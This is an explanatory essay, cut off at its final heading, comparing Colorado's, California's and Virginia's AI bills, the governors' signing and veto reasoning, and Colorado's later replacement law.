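# Jared Polis, Gavin Newsom and Glenn Youngkin on state AI bills

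## The three bills and the choice each governor faced

Jared Polis, Gavin Newsom and Glenn Youngkin were the governors of Colorado, California and Virginia when their legislatures passed three of the first broad American bills on artificial intelligence. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so the states wrote their own. Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's House Bill 2094 on 24 March 2025.

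The Colorado and Virginia bills aimed to prevent unlawful discrimination and covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The California bill covered a handful of very large models and aimed to prevent mass death and destruction. A firm could have many duties under one kind of bill and none under the other.

### What a governor can do with a bill

A governor who receives a bill can sign it, veto it, or leave it alone, in which case it normally becomes law without a signature. HB 2094 would have become law that way if Youngkin had not acted by 24 March, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Virginia's governor can also return a bill with amendments, a power Polis and Newsom lacked. Baker Botts' *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025, Now Awaits Governor's Approval* (2025) lists this among Youngkin's options. He proposed amendments to 160 bills from the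 2025 session and vetoed 157, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). One of the 160 was another AI bill, on the use of AI tools in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. He vetoed HB 2094. In all three states, the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A governor who signs a bill can publish a signing statement, a letter giving views on it. The letter has no legal force, so the reservations Polis expressed in his did not change the text of SB 24-205.

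### Colorado's SB 24-205

Almost everything in SB 24-205 depended on the term "high-risk". The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), defined an AI system as high-risk if, in use, it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, credit, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost and terms. To be a substantial factor, the system's output had only to assist the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, so a score that a loan officer read alongside several other documents could qualify. The bill exempted everyday technologies such as spreadsheets, spam filters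 and chatbots with an acceptable-use policy, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

The developer, which builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it on people, both owed consumers reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful unequal effect on it, resulting from the use of AI. The Colorado Sun (2024) noted that intent did not matter. Because reasonable care is a vague standard, legislators paired it with a rebuttable presumption. In any enforcement action, a firm that had carried out the bill's specific duties would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise. In practice, a compliance department would have worked from the list of those duties.

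Developers had to give deployers documents covering the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of its training data, its limitations, how the developer had tested it and tried to reduce bias, and how a person should use and monitor it. The documents had to contain enough information for the deployer to complete an impact assessment. Developers also had to post a public summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed discrimination risks. If a developer learned that its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had at most 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. The bill did not compel anyone to disclose trade secrets.

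Deployers carried the heavier load:

- They needed a risk-management programme, which they could model on the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.
- They had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. It described the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks, performance and safeguards.
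- They had to tell people, before the decision, that a high-risk system would make or shape it.
- If the decision went against someone, they owed that person the main reasons, including how far the system had contributed and where its data came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.
- They had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

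A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees was exempt from the programme, the assessment and a public website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the intended uses and passed the developer's assessment on to consumers. It still had to provide the notice and the appeal. A separate provision, not limited to high-risk systems, required any business offering AI meant to interact with consumers to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

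Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a violation counted as an unfair trade practice. A firm had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent.

As introduced in April, the Colorado General Assembly's bill of the same title (2024) also required documentation from makers of general-purpose models and machine-readable marks on synthetic content, and it let district attorneys enforce the law too. Legislators struck these provisions during the session but loosened the bill's definitions, so the final version covered more software. The introduced version had covered only systems "specifically developed and marketed" (or substantially modified) for consequential decisions, and it had counted an output as a substantial factor only if it was a "key factor" in a human's thinking.

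### Virginia's HB 2094

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) followed nearly the same template. It had the same two roles, the same duty of care with the same presumption, and the same sequence of documentation, risk programme, impact assessment, notice and appeal. The attorney general was again the only enforcer, and individuals could not sue under the act.

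Virginia's HB 2094 had much narrower definitions than Colorado's law. It covered only systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. An output was a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that it was used without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. A system therefore fell outside the bill if a person meaningfully considered its output, whereas having a human decision-maker changed little under Colorado's law.

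It was unclear whether the bill covered job applicants. It defined a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context and expressly excluded anyone acting in an employment context, yet it listed "access to employment" among the consequential decisions. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins thought that applicants were ostensibly covered, but a court might have disagreed.

Other provisions narrowed the bill further. It exempted telehealth providers and self-driving vehicles. It treated banks as compliant if they were subject to any published regulatory guidance on high-risk AI, whereas Colorado required that guidance to be at least as strict as its own act. Deployers had to provide the explanation and the appeal only if the adverse decision was based on data that the person had not supplied directly. Neither developers nor deployers had a standing duty to report discrimination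 to the attorney general, who could give a violator 45 days to fix the violation. Penalties were up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a wilful one.

Virginia's bill went further than Colorado's in a few places. It had no exemption for small deployers, counted decisions about parole and marital status as consequential, and required developers of high-risk generative systems to make synthetic output identifiable, a duty that Colorado had dropped. Still, Williams Mullen's *Virginia's High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025) described the bill's scope as narrower than Colorado's, which is plainly right about the number of systems it would cover.

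### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and contained nothing on hiring or lending. Until 2027, a "covered model" would be one that both took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing at market cloud prices. A firm that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, would count as a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would reset the computing thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds would stay in the statute and rise with inflation.

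The act aimed to prevent "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be crimes when committed by a person. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

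Most of the duties took effect before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the developer had to describe how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, an important limit for companies that release their models for anyone to download.

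Before release, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about safety incidents, including the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The bill protected employees who reported dangers. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

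The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. A violator could also owe damages. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, would approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance before they took effect.

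| | SB 24-205, Colorado | HB 2094, Virginia | SB 1047, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Algorithmic discrimination | Algorithmic discrimination | Mass casualties or damage of $500 million and more |
| Trigger | AI makes or helps to make a consequential decision | AI output is the principal basis of such a decision | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Main duties | Documentation, risk programme, impact assessment, notice, appeal | The same, with more exemptions | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, incident reports |
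| Maximum civil penalty in the bill | None of its own; unfair trade practice | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| Key date | 1 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Audits from 1 January 2026 |
| Final votes | House 41–22, Senate 28–7 | House 52–46, Senate 21–19 | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 |
| Governor | Signed | Vetoed | Vetoed |

### Two firms under the three bills

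Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer with 400 staff interviews the top 20 names on each list. Under the Colorado bill, the firm is a developer and the employer is a deployer, because the ranking is a recommendation that the employer uses as a basis for deciding whom to interview. The firm supplies the documents and the public summary. The employer runs the risk programme and the yearly assessment, tells applicants about the software, and gives rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal.

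In Virginia, whether HB 2094 applies depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking. If everyone below twentieth place is automatically rejected, the ranking is the principal basis and the bill probably applies, subject to the doubt about applicants. If the recruiter reads all the applications and treats the ranking as one opinion among several, the bill does not apply. The firm could also argue that ranking is a "preparatory task", which the bill exempted. SB 1047 does not apply to the firm because its software costs far less than $100 million to train.

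A laboratory that spends $150 million on computing to train one model exceeds California's cost threshold. It also exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations if computing costs less than $1.50 per 10^18 operations. The laboratory needs its protocol and shutdown capability before training starts, and its tests, audits and incident reports later. It could face a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation that led to serious harm, and up to $45 million for a later one.

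Size alone triggers no duties in Colorado or Virginia. If the laboratory releases a chatbot, Colorado requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI where this is not obvious. If it sells the model for screening tenants, it becomes a developer of a high-risk system, like any other vendor. The law is less clear when a customer decides on its own to use a general-purpose model to screen tenants. Colorado defined a high-risk system by what it did once deployed, but the developer's duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses".

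### Votes and lobbying

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, to write SB 24-205 and an identical Connecticut bill. They hoped that other states or Congress would copy them. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto Maroney's bill, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The Connecticut bill failed. The Polis administration and others urged Rodriguez to turn his bill into a task force, but he went ahead without Connecticut. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

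The Senate first passed the bill 23 to 11 on 3 May. The House passed an amended version 41 to 22 on 8 May, and the Senate approved that version 28 to 7 the same day (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). About six House Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis the day before he signed that the process had been "rushed". It objected that the definition of AI could cover all software, and that people could appeal any decision they disliked because they couldn't know whether it was discriminatory. The Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group also opposed the bill, while TechNet, a national industry group, sought amendments and got some. Consumer advocates wanted a stronger bill. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group,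 told The Colorado Sun that enforcement was weak and the small-business exemption too wide, but that the bill was as good as he could hope for, since it originated in model legislation from a human-resources software company. Workday, which makes such software, congratulated Polis on the bill and said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. People at the Capitol talked of a veto, although Polis had told reporters that the long delay before the act took effect left time to improve it.

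Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047. Counts of its final votes differ. On the day of each vote, Wiener's office reported 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The article on the act in Kris Yotam's wiki gives the later figures of 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, and the roll call on the tracking site FastDemocracy (2024) also shows 48 Assembly votes in favour. California legislators may add or change votes after the roll closes if the result stands, which probably explains the gap. On the later count, the Assembly was six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

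Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it. The AI company Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom had until 30 September to decide. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills from that session that were sent to his office.

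HB 2094 had the thinnest support of the three. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) lists votes of 51 to 47 in the Virginia House and 21 to 19 in the Senate, then 52 to 46 when the House accepted the Senate's version. Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats and 21 of the 40 Senate seats, so the bill reached Youngkin, a Republican, with almost no support from his own party. It also faced opposition from the other side. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to EPIC's *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*. Supporters never had close to enough votes for an override, and the House sustained Youngkin's veto on 2 April 2025.

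## The reasons each governor gave

Polis explained his signature in a letter to the Colorado General Assembly, and Newsom and Youngkin explained their vetoes in messages to their legislatures. Each wrote that he supported governing AI in some form but feared that the bill before him would hold back innovation.

### The three documents

Polis wrote that he appreciated the sponsors' interest in preventing discrimination, and he encouraged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, as The Hill reported. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes him as writing that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He asked legislators to re-examine that approach. He also objected that the law created a "complex compliance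 regime" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*.

He nevertheless found the bill's guardrails, limitations and long lead time "adequate for me to sign this legislation today". The law would not take effect for 21 months, and he told industry leaders and others to use the time to "fine tune" it. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, a commentary from a free-market think tank that shared his criticisms, likened the letter to a veto notice. The comparison fits the letter's contents, but the delay made a signature possible because Polis expected the legislature to rewrite the law before any company had to obey it. A week later, AFSA (2024), a trade association for lenders, joined other industry groups in urging him to continue the work with legislators outlined in his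 letter. Colorado replaced the law in 2026, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported.

Newsom (2024) focused on the threshold of cost and computing power that determined which models SB 1047 covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also took no account of whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet it applied strict standards to even the "most basic functions" of a large system. He did not criticise the audits, the shutdown requirement or the penalties. He agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and bad actors must face enforceable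 consequences.

Youngkin's message, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), deals mostly with Virginia's economy. He credited his administration with helping to launch 10,000 startups and adding thousands of technology jobs, and he warned that HB 2094 would undermine this progress. He argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He also argued that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry and would most burden small firms without large compliance departments. He pointed to Executive Order 30, which he signed in January 2024. The order set guidelines for responsible use of AI across the state's executive branch, according to StateScoop's *Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoes AI discrimination bill*, and Youngkin wrote that it also brought together a task force of industry experts to work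 with his administration. He did not name any provision of HB 2094 that he would have changed.

### Size or use

Newsom wanted a law to take account of how people use an AI system, and he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring critical decisions. The Colorado and Virginia bills applied when AI shaped decisions of that kind, about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Polis and Youngkin found those bills too burdensome.

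The three positions do not strictly contradict one another. Each governor judged only his own state's bill, and Polis and Youngkin objected to the duties that came with the high-risk label, not to sorting systems by use. Newsom did not say that he would have signed a bill like Colorado's. Still, a legislator who tried to meet Newsom's objection by copying SB 24-205 would have faced the objections that Polis and Youngkin raised.

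Newsom had a good point about small models. A specialised model for designing proteins might cost far less than $100 million to train and still help someone make a biological weapon. SB 1047 partly met his call for adaptability, because it would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. But the bill fixed the cost threshold in statute, so the agency could not have lowered it to cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

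Newsom's argument was weaker when he contrasted the threshold with a system's "actual risks". Under SB 1047, size determined which developers had to test for critical harms, and the test results then determined whether they could release the model. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line review of the veto message, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That slightly understates the requirements, which also included yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down, but it fits the central duty. A developer whose model proved harmless would have had to complete paperwork but could then have released it.

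Timing is another argument for a size threshold. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it begins, so it can secure the model and write its safety protocol in time. Nobody knows at that stage what customers will do with a general-purpose model, which one may use to draft emails and another to screen tenants. A use-based law also does little about the theft of a model's weights, or about a model that acts in ways no user requested, because neither involves a customer putting the system to a regulated use. Expensive training is a rough guide to capability at best, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. That is a reason to keep revising the threshold, and perhaps to add a second test for specialised models.

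Wiener's reply to the veto was mostly about corporate power. He called it a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. His reply doesn't answer Newsom's objection about small models, but it does explain why supporters saw SB 1047's focus on a handful of very rich companies as a strength. Newsom's objection shows that the bill left smaller models uncovered, but that is a poor reason to leave the largest ones uncovered too. A year later, Newsom accepted state oversight of advanced AI when he signed SB 53, and he gave his reasons in a message that opens with the state's need to respond to safety incidents (Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*).

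### Small firms and large ones

Polis and Youngkin worried about small firms because their states' bills regulated AI by how it is used, and such rules can cover a startup with five employees that sells software for screening tenants. SB 1047 instead used a size threshold, which exempts small companies by design, and Newsom had nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill left smaller models alone.

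Colorado's law supports Polis on this point, because it partially exempted small deployers but not small developers. Youngkin's case was even stronger because, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination*, HB 2094 did not exempt small businesses at all.

How much compliance would have cost is much less certain. Youngkin gave no figure, and the available estimates come from opponents of such laws:

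- Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, put the total cost of HB 2094 to Virginia's AI businesses at $290 million in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025).
- The Virginia Institute for Public Policy expected small businesses to pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations to pay more than $10 million, according to Augusta Free Press' *Virginia bill could raise costs for businesses in pursuit of AI guidelines*.
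- Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year, under a similar California law for larger businesses.

An expense of $10,000 a year would be an irritation to a small business, but $500,000 may ruin it, so a range that includes both doesn't show whether the burden was "especially onerous". The $20,000 figure, from a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, suggests the burden was near the bottom of that range.

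Opponents also argued that heavy rules protect the largest companies from competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank, said in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that only large American technology firms could afford to comply with Europe's rules. Kovacevich likewise thought that Google and Nvidia would barely notice the expense. Workday, a large software vendor, welcomed Colorado's law, which fits this argument, although the reason Workday gave was that it wanted a common approach across the states.

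A legislature can exempt small firms, and Youngkin could have returned HB 2094 with an amendment that added Colorado's exemption for small deployers, or a wider one. His outright veto suggests that he objected to the framework itself, as does his description of it as one that "stifles progress." He also left out the harm to people who lose a job or an apartment because of a faulty score. HB 2094 would have shifted some of the expense of finding such faults onto the companies that sell and use the software.

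### Whether existing law was enough

Youngkin thought existing law already dealt with discrimination. Polis thought SB 24-205 went beyond existing law because it covered unintentional discrimination. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no adequate justification. The more broadly this doctrine applies, the more unintentional discrimination existing law already covers, which weakens Polis's objection and strengthens Youngkin's.

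*Disparate Impact*, a guide from the legal advocacy group Public Justice, gives the example of a New Mexico shop owner with a hiring requirement that 41% of the state's non-Hispanic white adults and 11% of its Native American adults meet. The requirement is unlawful if it has no legitimate connection to the needs of the business, whatever the owner intended. The Supreme Court accepted the same reasoning for housing in 2015. A non-profit had argued that the way Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing led to racial segregation in Dallas, and the Court rejected the state's argument that the Fair Housing Act covered only intentional discrimination (FindLaw, 2024).

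Polis's account of anti-discrimination law was too narrow for employment and housing, two of the main fields that SB 24-205 covered. But it had some basis, since courts differ on which other statutes allow claims based on effects alone, and four of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices dissented in the Texas case. In the main dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called the ruling a "serious mistake" and complained that even a city's good-faith attempt to enforce housing standards could get it sued. Polis had a similar worry about well-meaning companies.

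But the wording of the law weakens Polis's objection. The Colorado General Assembly defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". On the most natural reading, "unlawful" refers to other statutes, so an unequal effect would count only where the law already forbade it. The definition also excluded the use of AI solely to test for bias or to widen a pool of applicants, as HR Dive pointed out. An employer could therefore test its own software for discrimination without the test itself breaking the law.

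Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* goes further than Polis and argues that the law should ban only specific, intentional conduct. That would leave very little of the law, because software has no intentions and an employer that buys a biased ranking tool usually doesn't know it is biased. R Street is harder to follow, because it praised Polis for objecting to the regulation of results and then wrote that the most important principle in regulating AI was to focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes".

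Polis raised a better question when he asked people to consider the effect of "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". An employer who uses software to reject applicants must complete an impact assessment, while one who rejects them on instinct does not, even if the software is fairer. Kovacevich made a similar point in Virginia when he wrote that bias exists both online and offline. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI company, asked Colorado Newsline whether the state was moving from punishing discrimination to policing the risk of it. It was, and the case for doing so is that a flawed product repeats its error for every employer that buys it, so it can affect far more applicants than one prejudiced manager. An assessment before use can catch the error once for all of those employers.

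This is also the main weakness in Youngkin's argument. Existing law mostly works after the fact, and only if the injured person suspects something. A job applicant may never learn that the employer used a tool to rank candidates. Even an applicant who finds out would need to know how the tool treats whole groups to argue disparate impact. HB 2094 would have required notice that AI was in use, an assessment of the system and, in some cases, reasons for a rejection. Youngkin was right that the discrimination itself was generally already unlawful, but the bill was mainly meant to help detect it. Kovacevich partly conceded the gap when he called on Virginia to strengthen its civil rights laws as well as enforce them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was more cautious than Youngkin and asked for a thorough review of how the bill would work alongside existing Virginia law.

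The bill's sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat from Manassas, described it as a balance between views that were "often diametrically opposed", according to Pluribus News. That responds more to Youngkin's charge that the bill was excessive than to his claim that existing law was sufficient. Maldonado had taken comments from business groups and consumer advocates and produced a bill narrower than Colorado's law, but neither side was satisfied. The privacy group EPIC wanted legislators to prohibit discriminatory AI tools outright, close loopholes in the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor", and remove the presumption that protected companies from liability. EPIC argued that the bill as drafted would encourage companies not to comply. If so, Virginians may not have lost much by the veto, but existing law could still be insufficient.

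Executive Order 30 does little to fill the gap left by Youngkin's veto of HB 2094. Ogletree Deakins pointed to the order when it wrote that the veto did not create a regulatory vacuum in Virginia. That is true for state agencies, but the order placed no duties on private landlords, banks or employers, the deployers that HB 2094 was about. The task force could advise Youngkin's administration, but it could not give a rejected applicant a right to reasons. Newsom cited his own September 2023 executive order, under which state agencies were studying AI threats to California's critical infrastructure. That order was limited in the same way, because it produced analysis for the government and placed no safety duties on the companies building the models.

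### Acting before the evidence is in

Both sides agreed that AI was changing quickly but drew opposite conclusions. Youngkin argued that a fixed framework would not suit a changing industry. Rodriguez, the sponsor of Colorado's bill, told Pluribus News that AI was evolving faster than legislators could make policy, "which is why this bill was so badly needed". The pace of change alone doesn't favour either side. It matters more whether a law can adapt, and calling HB 2094 "rigid" was only partly fair. The bill let companies follow recognised risk-management frameworks, which experts can update without the legislature, but its definitions and duties would have stayed the same until legislators amended them.

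Newsom set the most explicit standard of the three governors. He wrote that a law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he would not accept one without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He named the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the right approach. His standard is hard to reconcile with his statement that the state must not wait for a catastrophe, because a harm that has never happened leaves no record to study. The best evidence available in advance would come from tests of what the models can do and from reports of near misses, and SB 1047 would have required developers to produce both. In a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that catastrophic threats "may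 materialize quickly" and called the veto a dangerous gamble. But Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold, and evidence that a danger exists does not show that a particular threshold will catch it.

Discrimination is easier to study because an investigator can compare how a system treats different groups, but people still disagreed about whether it was a problem in Colorado. Reason Foundation called the law "a solution looking for a problem" because there were no documented cases of AI discrimination in the state. Consumer advocates told The Colorado Sun that such discrimination was already happening in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums. Both could be true, because few cases will be documented in any one state when companies don't have to disclose that they use AI and nobody has to check its results. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence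 that discrimination wasn't happening, but it also means that legislators were guessing at the size of the problem.

Polis signed the bill first and asked for evidence afterwards. If Congress did not step in, he wanted the legislature to amend the law in line with evidence-based recommendations, according to TSS Colorado, and he wanted the discussions to start from a "robust understanding" of how the industry was developing. This approach left Colorado with a law to improve, while Virginia and California had to start again. But it also had a flaw, because no company had to complete an impact assessment or report discrimination to the attorney general until the law took effect. The months Polis set aside for learning would therefore pass without the information the law was meant to collect.

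## What each governor did after the decision

Colorado's legislature postponed SB 24-205 and then repealed it before it took effect, so no company had to complete an impact assessment under it, and the state never got the information the law was meant to collect. Polis signed its replacement in May 2026. Newsom signed a lighter law on frontier models a year after his veto and has since approved a good deal more AI regulation. Youngkin signed no substitute for HB 2094 before his term ended in January 2026.

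### Colorado's two years of revision

On 13 June 2024, less than a month after signing the law, Polis published an open letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez. They promised to revise the law and said they were open to delaying it. Colorado companies had warned them that a broad definition of AI, combined with "proactive disclosure requirements", could lead to job losses and make it harder to raise capital. Rodriguez's signature was a concession, since he had refused a few weeks earlier to turn his bill into a task force.

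Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, the first attempt to revise the law, near the end of the 2025 session. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the bill "inadequate". He wanted it to require deployers to disclose their use of AI but not to carry out impact assessments, and he wanted startups exempt. He also warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. He recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix the bill in the remaining days. Rodriguez withdrew the bill, and a last-minute push for a delay also failed.

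Polis called a special session in August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on its agenda. Legislators again could not agree on substantive changes to the law, so they only delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

The agreement came in the spring of 2026 and built on proposals from a working group that Polis had formed. By then a federal court had blocked enforcement of the 2024 law, SB 24-205, in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists SB 26-189 as under deliberation on 1 May, passed on 12 May and signed on 14 May. Weiser had complained that the 2024 law moved through the legislature too quickly. Its replacement also moved quickly, but it followed two years of argument. Several Republicans sponsored it, including the Senate minority leader, Cleave Simpson. Rodriguez told CBS News that with the first law he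 had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

### What SB 26-189 dropped and kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* removed the old law's core requirements. Developers and deployers no longer have a duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers don't need a risk-management programme or impact assessments, and nobody has to report discrimination to the attorney general.

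The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. It applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the output could have changed the outcome. Legal services are no longer a covered field.

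The employer in the earlier example, which interviews the 20 applicants its software ranks highest, must give notice that it uses the software. It can do this with a prominent link on its careers page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the decision and the part the ranking played in it. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the software's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but not the score. The applicant can ask for review by a trained person who has the authority to reverse the decision, considers the underlying evidence and does not default to the ranking.

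The employer owes that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This could be a large exception when 2,000 people apply for one job. The 2024 law required human review where technically feasible, and an employer could rarely have argued that it was technically impossible for a person to read an application.

The bigger loss is in detecting bias. A rejected applicant cannot tell from one file whether the software ranks older people lower, and the employer no longer has to check. Some companies may still check for other reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) points out that Colorado's privacy law already requires some companies to state whether they have evaluated a profiling system for fairness or bias. Companies must also keep compliance records for three years, which could help someone who sues.

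Such a lawsuit would rest on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, which largely addresses Polis's complaint about a separate framework for AI. SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids contract terms that make one cover the other's liability for discrimination. For example, a vendor that sells a biased ranking tool can't make the employer cover the vendor's liability.

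The new law matches the June 2024 letter much less closely:

| Change promised in June 2024 | Outcome in SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| Cover only the most high-risk systems, with a definition aligned to federal and other states' rules | Narrower than before, but broader than California's privacy rules |
| Regulate developers, not small firms that use third-party software | Not done; deployers of every size owe notice, explanation and review |
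| Replace proactive disclosure with investigation after the fact | Reports to the attorney general ended; disclosure to consumers became the centre of the law |
| Make the consumer's appeal a complaint to the attorney general | Not done; the consumer asks the deployer for human review |
| Make Colorado welcoming to early-stage companies | Lighter duties and, until 2030, usually 60 days to fix a violation; no startup exemption |

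Polis got the lighter law he wanted, but the legislature kept proactive disclosure, which the letter had proposed to drop, and removed almost everything else. Weiser had already moved toward this approach by May 2025, when he suggested disclosure by deployers as a first step. Disclosure is probably the cheapest of the original duties to carry out and the hardest to argue against.

The missing exemption for small firms matters less than it seems, because the 2024 law excused small deployers only from duties that no longer apply to anyone. They always owed the notice and the appeal. Colorado has more clearly failed to align with other states. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's rules, 1 January 2027, but exempt most small businesses and cover only systems that substantially replace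 human decision-making. Colorado's rules could therefore cover an employer that California's do not, if its recruiters properly weigh the ranking against other evidence.

### The attorney general's rules

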